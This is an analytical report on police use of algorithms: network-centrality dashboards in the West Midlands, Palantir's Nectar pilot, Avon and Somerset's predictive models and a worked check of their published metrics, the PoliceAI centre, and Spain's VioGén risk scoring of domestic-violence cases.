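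The lab judged success by the size of the largest set of people still connected after removals. It estimated that removing about six people from one real group would shrink this set by roughly a quarter. In the invented network, the algorithm would choose Donna first, and removing her would cut the largest connected set from seven people to three. The measure would count this as a great success even though nobody would have stopped offending. If the unseen link between Craig and Femi existed, the other six would still be connected without her.

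Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025) tested how much this kind of error matters in real networks in *Garbage in Garbage out*. They used records of a London youth gang (54 people), the 'Ndrangheta mafia (139), a New York cocaine ring (28) and the group behind the Madrid train bombings (17), along with artificial networks of 50. They ranked the members by nine methods, including degree, betweenness and Katz centrality. Then they removed people in rank order, as if police were arresting them one at a time, and tracked the size of the largest connected set.

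Their score averages that size over the series of removals, so a low score means the network broke into pieces quickly. With complete data, the cocaine ring scored 0.108 and the 'Ndrangheta 0.332. The ring depended on a few people, whereas the mafia had many alternative connections.

The researchers next hid a random share of the people and repeated the exercise 1,000 times for each method and each level of missing data. Hiding 20% of the people severely impaired the leading methods. For the London gang and the 'Ndrangheta, police would have needed nearly complete knowledge to break up the network efficiently. Mistaken links did much less harm. When Yeung and colleagues added, deleted or redirected one link per person, the networks fell apart almost as fast as before, and the methods were seriously impaired only when errors affected a large share of the members.

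This result is reassuring for a police force planning a campaign against a gang, because a few wrong names may hardly change how fast the gang collapses. But each wrong name could still lead officers to the wrong person. Real gaps in police records are also unlikely to be random, because some people take care to avoid surveillance. In a further simulation, leaders of centralised networks repeatedly dropped a link to their best-connected associate, who then gained new links elsewhere. After enough changes, these networks became much harder to break up.

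Catlin and colleagues studied missing links between people already known to police. They used records from Operation Cicala, a 612-day investigation of cocaine and hashish smuggling into Italy. The records contained 1,344 phone calls and meetings, which gave a network of 128 people and 280 links. About 65% of the people were under surveillance, and the others entered the records through contact with them.

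The researchers accepted every recorded link as real and assumed that police might have missed a link between any other pair of people. They set one probability of a missed link for people under surveillance and another for everyone else, then recalculated the Katz scores and compared the rankings, giving extra weight to changes near the top. When they treated the whole investigation as one network, the rankings stayed fairly stable until about 20% of the network had changed. Rankings that followed people over shorter periods were less certain, especially for those not under surveillance.

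Some of this stability may come from the method. Catlin and colleagues calculated an average network that gave every possible unseen link a small strength, instead of repeatedly drawing particular links at random. An average network can't show what happens when police miss one crucial link, such as Craig's with Femi. They also didn't add people the police might have missed, although missing people distorted the results most in the other study.

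Data from Operation Cicala suggest that the most prominent members of a closely watched network rank highly on any measure of centrality. Degree and Katz centrality gave the same top ten, and betweenness changed only one name. But when the researchers followed these ten over time, only six remained central throughout. Three became less central, and one became more central after police arrested a leading trafficker. A ranking that combines two years of records can therefore place someone near the top because of things they stopped doing long ago.

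### What the ethics committee asked for

The ethics committee has members from universities, industry, public bodies, charities and policing. It has met at least quarterly since 2019, according to *Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)*, and can advise the force but not overrule it. The committee received so many network projects that members with data science expertise prepared a primer, which the committee discussed in July 2021.

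*Social Network Analytics in Policing and Security*, a primer by the consultant and committee member Derek Dempsey, presents police network analysis as mainly descriptive. The analysis helps investigators find connections already in their records. Dempsey estimates that plain diagrams without centrality scores account for perhaps 90% of real and effective use, and says the meaning of the scores is still open to debate.

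The word "descriptive" fits a diagram, but it fits the West Midlands dashboard less well because the dashboard lists people in order of removal. Such a list is a recommendation, even if officers are free to ignore it. The committee had already asked in June to look closely at how the dashboard set these priorities.

Much of the primer concerns spurious links, which Dempsey illustrates with examples from fraud investigation. An American insurer's software flagged military bases as suspicious because everyone who filed a claim from the same base shared an internet address. A system in Turkey built huge networks of people called Mohammed. In a small town with one big employer, a shared workplace can connect half the population. The usual fix is to exclude the misleading address or stop using that type of information.

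Approximate matching causes subtler mistakes. Two people with "the same address" may live in the same flat, the same block or merely the same postcode, and Dempsey wants the display to show which. He also warns against relying on indirect links. If police link A to B and B to C, they need further evidence before treating C as an associate of A. After a few more steps almost anybody can be connected to almost anybody else, so large networks tend to contain many links that mean little. Because a police database contains only people whom police have recorded, repeated searches can keep past offenders under permanent suspicion.

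West Midlands Police's *Operating Principles for Network Analyses* (2021), a draft from the same summer, gave users more practical instructions. Only intelligence staff and senior officers responsible for the threat would have routine access to the dashboards. They would have to check the original record before acting, watch for bias and report errors to the lab. If they had passed on wrong information, they would have to alert whoever received it. They were not to base a decision to target a person or group directly on the dashboard.

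The draft kept the dashboard's output inside the force, with one exception. Other police bodies, such as the regional organised crime unit, could submit a list of names and learn whether each person was in the network, along with a "harm score" based on the seriousness of recorded crimes. They would not see the links behind these results.

Committee members liked the draft but found gaps. They asked how the force would remove mistakes that had already spread to other agencies, and how officers would judge the reliability of a network, which is itself a new piece of intelligence. They recommended that the work continue with minor amendments, including better record-keeping and procedures to ensure that the tool supported decisions rather than making them.

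Committee members also worried about victims. Parrott told them that the force's child sexual exploitation network could identify victims, and that some people in it would be classed as both victims and offenders. A separate dashboard on organised exploitation placed people on a scale from victim to perpetrator. The July minutes of the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2021) record that being 19 moved a person one point towards perpetrator. One member objected that adults can be exploited too. Another suggested deducting points for children without adding any for adults. The committee advised major amendments, and the dashboard did not go into use that year because a funding bid had failed.

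It is unclear whether the West Midlands force still uses its network dashboards. In reply to a request about its 2025 projects, West Midlands Police listed four predictive models, including one that estimates whether a stalker will go on to commit more harmful crimes. None was a network analysis, but the force may not have counted a map of existing links as a prediction.

### Checking one person's place in the network

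If the dashboard puts Donna at the top, an analyst deciding whether to recommend any action should start by opening the records behind her two links and checking their dates. The West Midlands dashboard showed the reference number for each source, so an analyst could find these records. The dates matter because a link stays in the network as long as the force keeps the record, even if the connection has faded. Police review records of many serious offences only every ten years, and keep those in the most serious category until the person's 100th birthday.

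The grading of each record needs the same attention, because a label on the dashboard can't replace the original grade. Officers grade the source as reliable, untested or not reliable, and separately record how the source came to know the information. The lab used only records from sources it counted as reliable, but these could include information the source had heard from somebody else. Most of the logs also predated a 2017 change in the grading system, and the lab's conversion table changed some sources' grades from "sometimes reliable" to "reliable".

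Next, the analyst has to check each log for an innocent reason why Donna appears in it. She is in one because she is Craig's sister and in the other because Eddie threatened her. The analyst should expect such explanations, because a network built this way will include relatives, neighbours, victims and rivals. Even if the logs contained no reason for mentioning her, the analyst would still have no evidence that she helped either man.

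Any remaining suspicion needs corroborating evidence from outside the records used to build the network. Donna's high rank can't corroborate the logs, because the computer calculated it from them. Two logs also don't corroborate each other if they repeat the same informant's story. The risk of circular evidence grows if the force updates the network every week, as West Midlands planned to. Officers who watch Donna because of her rank may write more logs about her, and the new links could push her rank higher.

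If the analyst still recommends action, somebody has to write down why and sign the decision. Under the draft principles, intelligence went to "tasking" meetings, where senior staff decide how to use the force's resources. Users were to keep relevant material and mention the dashboard in their reports, but no named person was asked to record why the force had chosen a particular individual. People still make the decision at such a meeting, but it can easily become unclear which of them is responsible for it.

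The written reason should include what the dashboard showed on the day, since the ranking may be different a week later. In June 2021 the force could not yet reconstruct this. Parrott told the committee that the software made it hard to track what each officer had seen, and the lab was working on the problem.

Donna may never get the chance to point out a mistake. The principles included sample guidance from a modern slavery dashboard, which classed the dashboard's output as sensitive and told staff not to disclose it to the defence without consulting the intelligence department. Police may have good reasons for this, such as protecting an informant, but it means the internal review may be the only time anyone asks whether Donna belongs in the network.

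### Nectar: joining the records of several forces

These checks get harder when the records come from several forces. Nectar, a pilot that began in 2023, uses software from the American company Palantir to combine existing police databases. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* describes several applications that run on the combined data. One uses data that police have extracted from phones to map where a person has been, and another uses AI to analyse and translate the phones' contents.

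Bedfordshire Police lead the pilot in the east of England. Wilding and Milmo obtained the force's data protection impact assessment, which sets out the project's privacy risks, for *UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network*. It describes a platform that would first bring data from nine forces into a single view, with hopes of a national system later. The platform combines crime records with other intelligence, such as financial information, to build profiles of suspects, victims, witnesses and children. It also processes sensitive details such as race, sexual orientation and political opinions.

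The assessment mentions profiles of people "about to commit a criminal offence", which sounds like prediction. But the Data Protection Act 2018, which requires police to distinguish between suspects, victims and witnesses, describes one category in very similar words, so the writer may only have copied the legal wording. Palantir denies that the software is used for predictive policing, and none of the reporting describes a risk score for individuals or a ranking by centrality.

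Software can affect whom police notice without scoring anyone. Palantir told Wilding and Milmo that, within eight days of starting work, Nectar had helped Bedfordshire's officers find over 120 young people at risk of abuse or exploitation. This could be very valuable, but the company did not say how many of them police already knew about or how many were really at risk, so the figure doesn't measure the system's precision.

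Bedfordshire's assessment says the software will "assist with decision making", and Palantir says its customers have complete control over how they use it. Both statements leave decisions and responsibility with the force, but neither explains how an officer should test a connection the platform has found. One of Dempsey's problems, deciding whether two records concern the same person, becomes especially important when databases are joined. The software or a member of staff has to decide this before the records can be combined, and a wrong match could give someone another person's associates and criminal record.

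Bedfordshire Police acknowledged in internal papers a "medium risk" that Nectar will process personal data in ways that are neither proportionate nor necessary, according to Computer Weekly. One database that feeds the platform held more than 1,000 records in 2025 on people who had not been charged with a crime. Police have to keep records on victims and on suspects they are still investigating, so these records don't prove misuse. But because Nectar draws on such records, an investigator who finds someone on it learns very little about whether that person has done anything wrong.

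Bedfordshire Police says that a panel of police officials and academics provides independent scrutiny of its use of AI. The force is also evaluating the project itself, while the consultancy Accenture carries out part of an audit. Accenture has a business partnership with Palantir and could profit if more public bodies bought the software. The force did not answer Computer Weekly's questions about this possible conflict of interest. In 2023, a German court ruling forced two states to review how their police used Palantir's software.

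Amin (2026), in *Revealed*, reported that five English forces (Leicestershire, Derbyshire, Lincolnshire, Northamptonshire and Nottinghamshire) decided in September 2026 to end a two-year pilot of Palantir software run by their regional organised crime unit. Ian Green, the unit's assistant chief constable, said it had considered funding and assessed what the project would deliver, but gave no details. One opposition MP took the decision as proof that the software was not as good as Palantir claimed, though Green's statement is equally consistent with a useful system that cost too much.

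The decision did not cover Bedfordshire's separate pilot, which involves seven eastern forces. Bedfordshire had spent £3.6 million on it, according to procurement figures that Amin cites, though it was unclear how far police were using the system in operations. Because the East Midlands unit did not say what its assessment found, the public cannot tell whether its reasons for leaving also apply in the east.

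## Avon and Somerset Police: what an accuracy of 99% can hide

In 2025 Avon and Somerset Police, the force that covers Bristol, disclosed that its model for predicting reoffending was more than 99% accurate but missed about two-thirds of the people who reoffended. Both figures can be true if hardly anyone reoffended during the test.

The model is part of a large programme that the force and Bristol City Council began in the mid-2010s. Much of what the public knows about the programme comes from a June 2026 investigation for Liberty Investigates, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED. Wilding and Burgess, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, identified at least 23 models from hundreds of pages of official documents. The newsroom's parent organisation, the civil liberties group Liberty, supports a legal case against the force and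 so is not neutral, but the main findings are based on the authorities' own records and on reviews of their work.

### One database, many scores

In 2014 the force's budget was being cut, and an official report had criticised its treatment of some victims of domestic abuse. Its head of performance thought predictive analytics was the solution. Gary Davies, a former police chief superintendent who ran the council's support for families, had a similar idea. A school might know that a child was missing more and more lessons, while the police knew that the child had just witnessed domestic abuse. People might not act on either fact alone, but someone who saw both could offer help before the family reached a crisis.

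In 2015, council and police staff moved into a Bristol police station to form a joint team, Insight Bristol. Its Think Family Database, launched in 2016, combined police intelligence with records on housing, schooling, benefits and mental health. The database holds records on about 475,000 current and former residents, according to *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects*, an account of the investigation by its local partner, The Bristol Cable.

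The team did not ask residents for consent. It relied on "legal gateways", laws that let public bodies share data for duties such as child protection. Davies argues that asking would have created a false impression of choice, because the agencies had to keep the records anyway. That argument is fair for the records but weaker for risk scores, since an agency can keep a record without computing a score from it.

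A police data scientist then built models using the database. One estimated a child's risk of sexual exploitation. The charity Barnardo's supplied anonymised data on about 1,000 children known to have suffered sexual abuse, and the model looked for children with similar records. Persistent absence from school, mental health concerns and going missing raised a child's score, and the model also used the child's links to other people. A second model, introduced in 2019, covered criminal exploitation, such as gangs using children to carry drugs. Its inputs included rent arrears and free school meals, which researchers at Cardiff University had warned could act as proxies for poverty.

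Social workers used the scores to decide which children to help first, and police used them to look for possible abusers. Safeguarding staff in schools could see the scores through an app. The data scientist told an audience in 2022 that the method was to put all the data in a bucket, stir it and "come out with a lovely risk score for everybody".

Other models predicted who would commit burglary, miss a court date, go missing or suffer domestic abuse. The force also built the Offender Management App, which was meant to hold data on about 300,000 people. Avon and Somerset Police's *Data science* puts the number of models deployed since 2013 at 40 to 50, which may include forecasts of demand for officers. On the same page, the force denies that any of its predictive analytics assess how likely a person is to commit a crime, but elsewhere it describes one model as giving the "risk of reoffending".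 The force may mean that its scores rank people rather than give probabilities, but ranking people by risk still compares how likely they are to offend.

### Why the council dropped two models

By 2023 council staff no longer trusted the child-exploitation scores. Bristol and neighbouring Somerset had hired Social Finance, a non-profit, to review the database. Its reviewers found that the database helped child protection staff respond sooner, but judged the risk scores the weakest part of the project. Bristol City Council's public summary, *Insight Bristol*, mentions only the favourable findings.

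One member of staff had complained by email that people who had suffered sexual offences in the past month were scoring below burglars. Others told the reviewers that some girls they knew to be victims of criminal exploitation never appeared in the results.

The reviewers traced the problem to a change of data. Police wanted to score children the same way in all five council areas the force covers. They couldn't agree data-sharing terms with the other councils, so they stopped using Bristol's data and relied on their own. The new scores took account of crimes and victims known to police but left out the social information used in the old ones. If a child's teachers were worried but the police had never met the child, almost nothing in the new data could raise the score.

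This complicates the objection about proxies for poverty. Using data on free school meals and rent arrears in a police model is intrusive, but the scores apparently became much worse at identifying vulnerable children once such data was removed. A council may therefore be unable to have both privacy and accuracy in the same model.

The council shut down both models in May 2023, and its staff described them as "not fit for operational use". Social Finance had wanted to test the models itself, but nobody could find the source code or the list of variables, so nobody can now rerun the models on old cases to count the children they wrongly flagged or missed. Neither authority appears to have kept a record of why it stopped using the models.

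Davies, who has since retired, says any harm was minimal because staff did not rely on the scores: "they didn't understand it and they didn't value it". Some of the evidence supports him. One worker told the reviewers that they wouldn't mention the database's results in a meeting, and Davies recalls that most of the children with the highest scores already had social workers. But at least one other worker did act on the scores for a time. They used to go through a list of 30 names, emailing people and checking details, and gave up only because it took too long.

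Distrust also does nothing for a child wrongly left off the list. It helps only when a social worker ignores a false alarm and so spares a family an unnecessary visit. Debbie Watson, a University of Bristol professor who has studied the project since 2022, believes the scores seriously affected some young people. Without a record of who saw which score and what they did next, neither Watson nor Davies can show how often this happened.

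Christine Townsend, who chairs the council's children's committee, said analytics had never replaced professional judgement. That could be true even if the scores determined which children a professional considered first. The council still uses a model that predicts which children will not be in education, employment or training.

### What the auditors made of the police data

The police gave WIRED more than 36,000 performance figures for 13 models, covering 2017 to 2024. Eticas, an AI auditing firm, reviewed them for the magazine and concluded that most of the models had low precision. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten of the people flagged by a burglary model were flagged correctly. Low precision alone doesn't make a model useless when the offence is rare, but some models' results also changed sharply between tests, which Eticas considered untypical of well-governed models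 in real use.

The force replied that it had never deployed the burglary model, and that an automated audit had kept testing it against an old file nobody had deleted. If so, the model's mistakes harmed nobody, and its poor results do not show how the force treated suspects. But nobody seems to have been reading the audit closely, because an abandoned model's failing results piled up for years before a journalist asked about them.

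Eticas was also unimpressed by the force's check for racial bias. A "bias check app" compared the average scores of white people and people of colour and found no significant difference. But two groups can have the same average score even if the model wrongly rates many more people in one of them as high risk. Checking for this would require comparing the model's errors in each group, and Eticas found no such test.

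The force's ethics committee anticipated some of these problems in March 2016, when it advised the force to make sure there was no bias and to tell the public how and why it was using such methods. The committee does not appear to have discussed predictive analytics again after 2017. The force's website describes a separate data science ethics group that reviews every project, but a spokesperson told WIRED that this group had never met because no model had raised a potential ethical issue. It is unclear how the group could have identified such an issue without meeting.

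### The arithmetic behind 99%

Avon and Somerset Police's *Predictive Data Science Models*, a published reply to a freedom of information request from June 2025, gives performance figures for nine models. For the model named "Offender", accuracy is 0.9925, precision 0.755 and recall 0.339. The requester also asked about true and false positives (correct and incorrect flags), but the force said it did not hold this as recorded information.

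The three published figures are enough to estimate the missing numbers, provided that they come from a single set of results. The calculation below is not the force's own. The model finds only 33.9% of reoffenders, so if the base rate is *b*, correct flags make up 0.339*b* of all records and reoffenders without a flag make up 0.661*b*. Since 24.5% of flags are wrong and 75.5% are right, wrong flags make up 0.339*b* × 0.245/0.755, or 0.110*b*. The two kinds of mistake add up to 0.771*b*. An accuracy of 0.9925 means that mistakes make up about 0.752% of records, so *b* is 0.752% divided by 0.771, or about 0.98%.

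For every 100,000 records, this gives:

| | Reoffend | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 331 | 107 | 438 |
| Not flagged | 645 | 98,917 | 99,562 |
| Total | 976 | 99,024 | 100,000 |

A rule that flagged nobody would be correct for 99.02% of these records, and the model is correct for 99.25%. Almost all of its accuracy comes from the large number of people who did not reoffend in the period.

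The model is still informative. Three in four of its flags are correct, and a flagged person is about 77 times as likely to reoffend as the average person scored. The danger is in treating the absence of a flag as reassurance, because the model does not flag 645 of the 976 reoffenders.

A base rate below 1% is surprisingly low for people whom police have recently linked to an offence. The test may have covered only a few weeks, or the three figures may not come from the same test. The force didn't publish how long the test lasted or how many people it included.

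There is a further reason for caution. The force also published a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for each model. This measure combines all four cells of the table into one number. It is 1 if every prediction is right, about 0 if the flags are no better than chance, and −1 if every prediction is wrong. With *TP* for correct flags, *FP* for wrong flags, *FN* for missed reoffenders and *TN* for people correctly left alone:

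MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

A model can't get a high MCC by clearing everybody, which makes the measure useful when the event is rare. The force gives 0.71 for the "Offender" model, but the table above gives about 0.50. A different base rate wouldn't explain the gap, because a model with this precision and recall can't have an MCC above 0.51. Averaging the results of several tests wouldn't explain it either. The published figures must come from different tests or cut-offs, or contain a mistake.

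The force probably made a mistake in the MCC formula for some of the other models. It published its figures to nine decimal places, which is precise enough to work out the smallest counts that fit them. The figures for its model of violent reoffending by children fit a test on 5,122 children, of whom 197 reoffended. The model would have flagged 102 children, 74 of them correctly. These counts give an MCC of 0.51, but the force reported 0.72.

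A different formula, the precision minus the ratio of wrong flags to unflagged people, gives the reported number to all nine decimal places. It also gives the published figure for each of the force's other three violence models. The result barely changes when a model misses more offenders, so a model that misses most of them can still look good. For the "Offender" model, the formula would give about 0.75, not the published 0.71, so there must be another error there, perhaps a figure copied from another test.

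### A violence model that is almost never wrong

For violent reoffending by adults, the force reports a precision of 0.985 and a recall of 0.996. The smallest whole numbers that fit these figures are 43,580 adults, of whom 1,682 reoffended. On those counts, the model flagged 1,701 people, 1,675 of whom reoffended, and missed seven reoffenders. The total also fits the figures for the model that predicts adult victims, so these counts are probably right.

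Such results are very hard to believe as forecasts. The model's area under the curve would have to be at least 0.995, while the best of six American pretrial tools reached 0.73. Violence often depends on a chance meeting or a sudden quarrel, which no list of past offences could predict.

One possible but unproven explanation is leakage, where information about the outcome has slipped into the inputs. Avon and Somerset Police's *Community Safety App and Early Intervention App*, another published reply, lists the inputs of a similarly named model of violent offending. These are counts of a person's recorded offences over different periods, such as the last three months, the last year, or three to six months ago.

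Suppose an analyst wants to test at the end of June whether the model could have predicted violence between April and June. The inputs must stop at the end of March. If the count for "the last three months" runs up to the end of June, the inputs for a man who punched somebody in May already include that offence, so the model would get almost every such case right. It would do much worse in real use, when the offence it has to predict hasn't happened yet. The list doesn't show the date from which the months are counted, so a reader can't tell from it whether this happened.

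The child-violence model's results are evidence against a leak that affected every model. If that model uses the same kinds of counts, a leak should have made it look nearly perfect too, but it identified only 38% of reoffenders. The adult model may have had a separate fault. For example, staff might have tested it on the same people whose records they used to build it. Decision trees, one of the force's main methods, can fit such records almost exactly. The force could resolve the question by comparing the scores it saved on one date with offences committed afterwards.

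Impressive early results have misled British police before. Futurism reported in 2020 that an experimental model of gun and knife violence had scored in the high 70s in early tests. It turned out to predict such violence less than 20% of the time, and the forces involved abandoned it.

### John Pegram's attempt to find out

John Pegram leads a Bristol group that campaigns for police accountability. He first heard of the Offender Management App in 2023, years after the force had built it, and suspected that he was on it. He had been convicted of assault for striking an officer in the face at an anti-fascist protest in 2017, although the officer accepted that it seemed to be an accident.

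In early 2024 Pegram asked the force how it was using his data, and it refused to say. Some months later, after he hired solicitors, it confirmed he was on the app but would not explain further. In 2025 it told him he had a profile but no risk score, because police had not linked him to any offence in the past two years. Pegram still doesn't know what else the profile contains or whether it affects how officers treat him. His lawyers gave notice in July 2025 that he intended to bring a legal challenge. The force has since said it is looking for an independent party to review its models.

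Pegram's difficulty is mainly secrecy, which a court could overcome by ordering the force to disclose his records. Disclosure might not be enough for a child who had a high exploitation score in 2019. Even if the score survives, nobody can explain it without the code or the variables. A family that wanted to blame someone would need to show that the score was wrong, that a named official relied on it, and that a reasonable official would not have. The missing records make all of this harder to prove, and a social worker who ignored the score would find it just as hard to clear their name.

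Families have trouble getting even the records that exist. The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn't safeguarding* (2026) follows a mother, given the pseudonym Naila, whose 14-year-old son was seriously assaulted outside his school in March 2025. Police referred him to social services because they suspected that a gang was recruiting him. The council had shut down the exploitation models almost two years earlier, so they can't have produced this suspicion directly. Naila wanted to know what had led to it. The council asked for her son to send a letter of consent from his school email account, and the information it eventually gave her didn't show how his data appeared in its systems.

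People who ask about the models in general have had little more success getting answers. The Information Commissioner's Office ruled in *Chief Constable Avon & Somerset Constabulary* (2025) that the force broke freedom of information law by failing to answer parts of a request about its "Reoffender" model. In *Use of AI Technologies*, its published reply to another request, the force said that it held no evaluations of AI systems and was not developing its own AI models. It took "AI" to mean standalone products, such as Microsoft's Copilot. The reply gave no indication that the force had published test results for nine models built by its own staff.

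The force's internal checks have sometimes worked. Avon and Somerset Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessments (DPIAs)* records that its data protection officer refused to approve a planned "Potential Offenders Dashboard", and the force never built it. The Offender Management App has a signed assessment of its privacy risks. But the Early Intervention App, which uses the violence model, had no completed assessment, and the force restricted access to a few users while staff prepared one.

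### PoliceAI and the promise of national testing

On 10 June 2026 the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre that will help the 43 forces of England and Wales adopt AI. It has £75 million over three years, and the government's announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, promises independent tests for accuracy and bias. The College of Policing, which sets standards for police forces, hosts the centre. The college's chief executive, Andy Marsh, was chief constable of Avon and Somerset while the force was expanding its predictive models.

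Marsh says the college's job is to test AI tools rigorously "and then spread them like wildfire through policing". Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* reports that he also hopes to use predictive tools to identify the 1,000 men who pose the greatest danger to women and girls. The centre's first-year priorities are more routine and include sorting digital evidence, analysing CCTV and preparing case files.

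*Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a Home Office factsheet, describes plans for an AI Lab that will test commercial and open-source models and let forces try them on data before using them on the public. National testing could help a good deal, because a small force may not employ anyone who would spot a miscalculated MCC or ask what score a model would get by flagging nobody. It is less clear whether the lab will examine models that forces have built themselves, as Avon and Somerset did.

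PoliceAI will also publish a register of the tools in use, with their risks and the checks that forces made before deploying them. The government promised a first version by autumn 2026. Police had contributed only two entries to an earlier government register of algorithms, which they did not have to join, according to DSIT, the department responsible for it. The government "expects" every chief constable to provide details for the new register and says it will act if they don't. Statewatch's *England and Wales*, an analysis by a civil liberties group, points out that forces may be able to leave out information they can withhold under freedom of information law, such as commercial secrets.

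The lab's published plans concentrate on testing before deployment, which may also be too early to catch the kind of failure that happened in Bristol. The child-exploitation models had been in use for years before police changed the data behind them, and according to the staff, the serious decline came after that change. A test in 2016 could not have detected it. Liberty's petition *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for continuous monitoring, a traceable record of how each system reached its results, and a named person accountable for every decision made with AI.

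Under the government's plan, chief officers, not PoliceAI, will remain responsible for deciding whether using a tool is ethical and what officers should do with its output. But in October 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, warned that staff who used AI in good faith could face misconduct investigations, and even dismissal, if their force had not made clear what it allowed.

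## Spain's VioGén: officers who could change the score and rarely did

When a woman in Spain reports violence by her partner or former partner, the police must calculate a risk score before she leaves the station. The software, VioGén, estimates how likely the man is to attack her again, and the result determines how much protection she gets. The Interior Ministry introduced it in 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. Spanish police must act on every VioGén score, unlike social workers in Bristol, who could ignore a score they distrusted. The officer handling the case may raise the score.

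### From the questionnaire to the judge

The current rules are in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an Interior Ministry order that took effect that June. The officer interviews the woman, fills in a form and tries to check her answers with witnesses, relatives, documents and the man. The 2019 version of the form had 35 indicators, such as whether he used a weapon, whether he has threatened suicide and whether she recently told him she wanted to leave. The officer marks each one yes, no or not known.

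The software then adds up the weights of the indicators that are present. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén, declined to give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula for its article *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). But an earlier version is public, and Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reproduces its main features. López Ossorio built that version from 3,907 cases reported in late 2015. Totals could run from 0 to about 77. A total above 9.353 meant low rather than negligible risk, and the cut-offs for medium, high and extreme risk were 21.886, 34.715 and 45.284.

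The three decimal places are false precision, because the answers often come from a woman in shock trying to remember the past six months. A woman with a total of 21.8 was rated low risk, and one with 21.9 medium risk. That rating affects the protection she gets, because each level adds compulsory measures to those of the levels below it.

| Level | Main protection added | Next reassessment if nothing happens |
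|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Occasional checks at her home, her work and her children's school | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, and a request to prosecutors for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | A permanent police guard for her and intensive monitoring of him | Within 72 hours |

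Officers may raise the risk level when they notice signs of danger that the indicators don't cover, but they may not lower it. Eticas describes the same restriction under the previous rules. The 2025 order also says the officer makes the final decision, whether or not they agree with the software, but an officer who thinks the level is too high can't change it.

The police report then goes to a judge and a prosecutor, with the risk level and a list showing how the officer marked each indicator, but not how much each one counted. The judge and prosecutor receive the results of later reassessments only if the level has gone up.

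### A figure from 2014

Critics of VioGén often point out that officers keep the computed level in about 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch attributes the figure to a 2014 study, which Eticas identifies as Jorge Zurita Bayona's doctoral thesis at the Autonomous University of Madrid. The Interior Ministry's book on the system, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), lists Zurita Bayona as a collaborator, so he was not an outside critic.

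The police have replaced the form at least twice since his thesis. The most recent figure seems to be one that officials gave The New York Times for a 2024 investigation, which The Star republished. It was also "about 95%", without a breakdown by year, police force or risk level. The officials may have made a new count or repeated the old number. A few months later, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025) described the 95% as the newspaper's own finding.

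Eticas also changes the figure's meaning in one passage, where it writes that 95% of police officers left the score alone. The thesis figure is a share of cases. Suppose officers had equal caseloads, and one in ten raised half of their scores while the others never raised any. Officers would still keep the level in 95% of cases, but a tenth of them would be making all the changes.

### Why officers might leave the level alone

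Eticas concludes from the 95% figure that VioGén is in practice an automated system. That may be right, but we would also see that figure if officers usually agreed with the software, or if raising the level was too burdensome for them.

The official statistics would be the same for three hypothetical officers who each assess 100 women and raise the software's risk level for only five. The first rates the women privately before looking at the screen. She thinks the software is right about 80, too severe about 15 and too lenient about five. She raises the five but has no power to lower the 15, so she keeps 95 levels without deferring to the software. The second thinks the software is too lenient about 25 women but raises only five levels, because he assumes it is more accurate than he is about the other 20. This is deference, and it is also automation bias if he had good evidence for his own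 view. The third is sure that 25 levels are too low but raises only five, because nobody is available to protect the other 20 women.

Lack of staff is a plausible reason officers rarely changed the score. An officer who raises a woman's risk from low to medium commits colleagues to checks on her home. A commander in Seville told the Times that about 20 new cases arrive every day, and a police union says some officers are responsible for more than 100 victims. Officers may also feel safer if they can blame a bad outcome on the computer.

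A little evidence suggests that agreement with the software doesn't fully explain why officers rarely changed its scores. According to Eticas, the legal scholar Estévez Mendoza observed in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres* that officers relied on the software more when the pandemic increased their workload. A heavier workload doesn't make the software more accurate, so it shouldn't make officers genuinely agree with it more often. But Eticas gives no numbers, and the change could reflect either deference or a shortage of patrols.

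The best test would be to have a random sample of officers record their own rating before the software shows them a level. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, recommends this order for decisions in general. The test would show how often officers disagreed with the level and kept it anyway. The ministry could then compare stations with different staffing. If officers overrode the software much more often where patrols were available, a shortage of patrols would be the likely reason they rarely did so elsewhere. If staffing made no difference, deference to the software would be more likely.

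If the ministry kept the totals from its more than seven million existing assessments, it could also check how often officers raised the risk level of women just below a cut-off. An officer judging independently would see hardly any difference between totals of 21.8 and 21.9. If officers draw the line between low and medium risk in about the same place as the software does, they should raise the level for roughly half of the women just below it. A rate of only 5% would be hard to explain by officers agreeing with the software.

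### What happened to women with low scores

About 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm, according to ministry figures that the Times obtained. The software ranked the two groups correctly, but "negligible" is a poor description of a one-in-twelve chance. The true rates are probably higher, because some women don't go back to the police.

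The Times also examined judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. The software had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. It may have failed these women, but the figure doesn't show that officers would have done better without it, because nobody knows how unaided officers would have rated the same 98 women. If they would have rated 70 of them that low, for example, the software was an improvement. A list of victims also leaves out the women who survived. If the software had rated every woman at extreme risk, no victim would have had a low rating, but the police could not have guarded all 92,000 women with active cases.

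From 2015 to 2021, between 87% and 94% of active cases were at the two lowest risk levels, according to figures that Eticas collected. Among the murdered women, the share was 56%. If the scores were worthless, the two shares would have been similar. Women at medium risk or above were therefore killed at several times the rate of women at the lower levels, even though they had more protection. This comparison is rough, because the killings span more than a decade and the distribution of active cases is not the same as that of first assessments.

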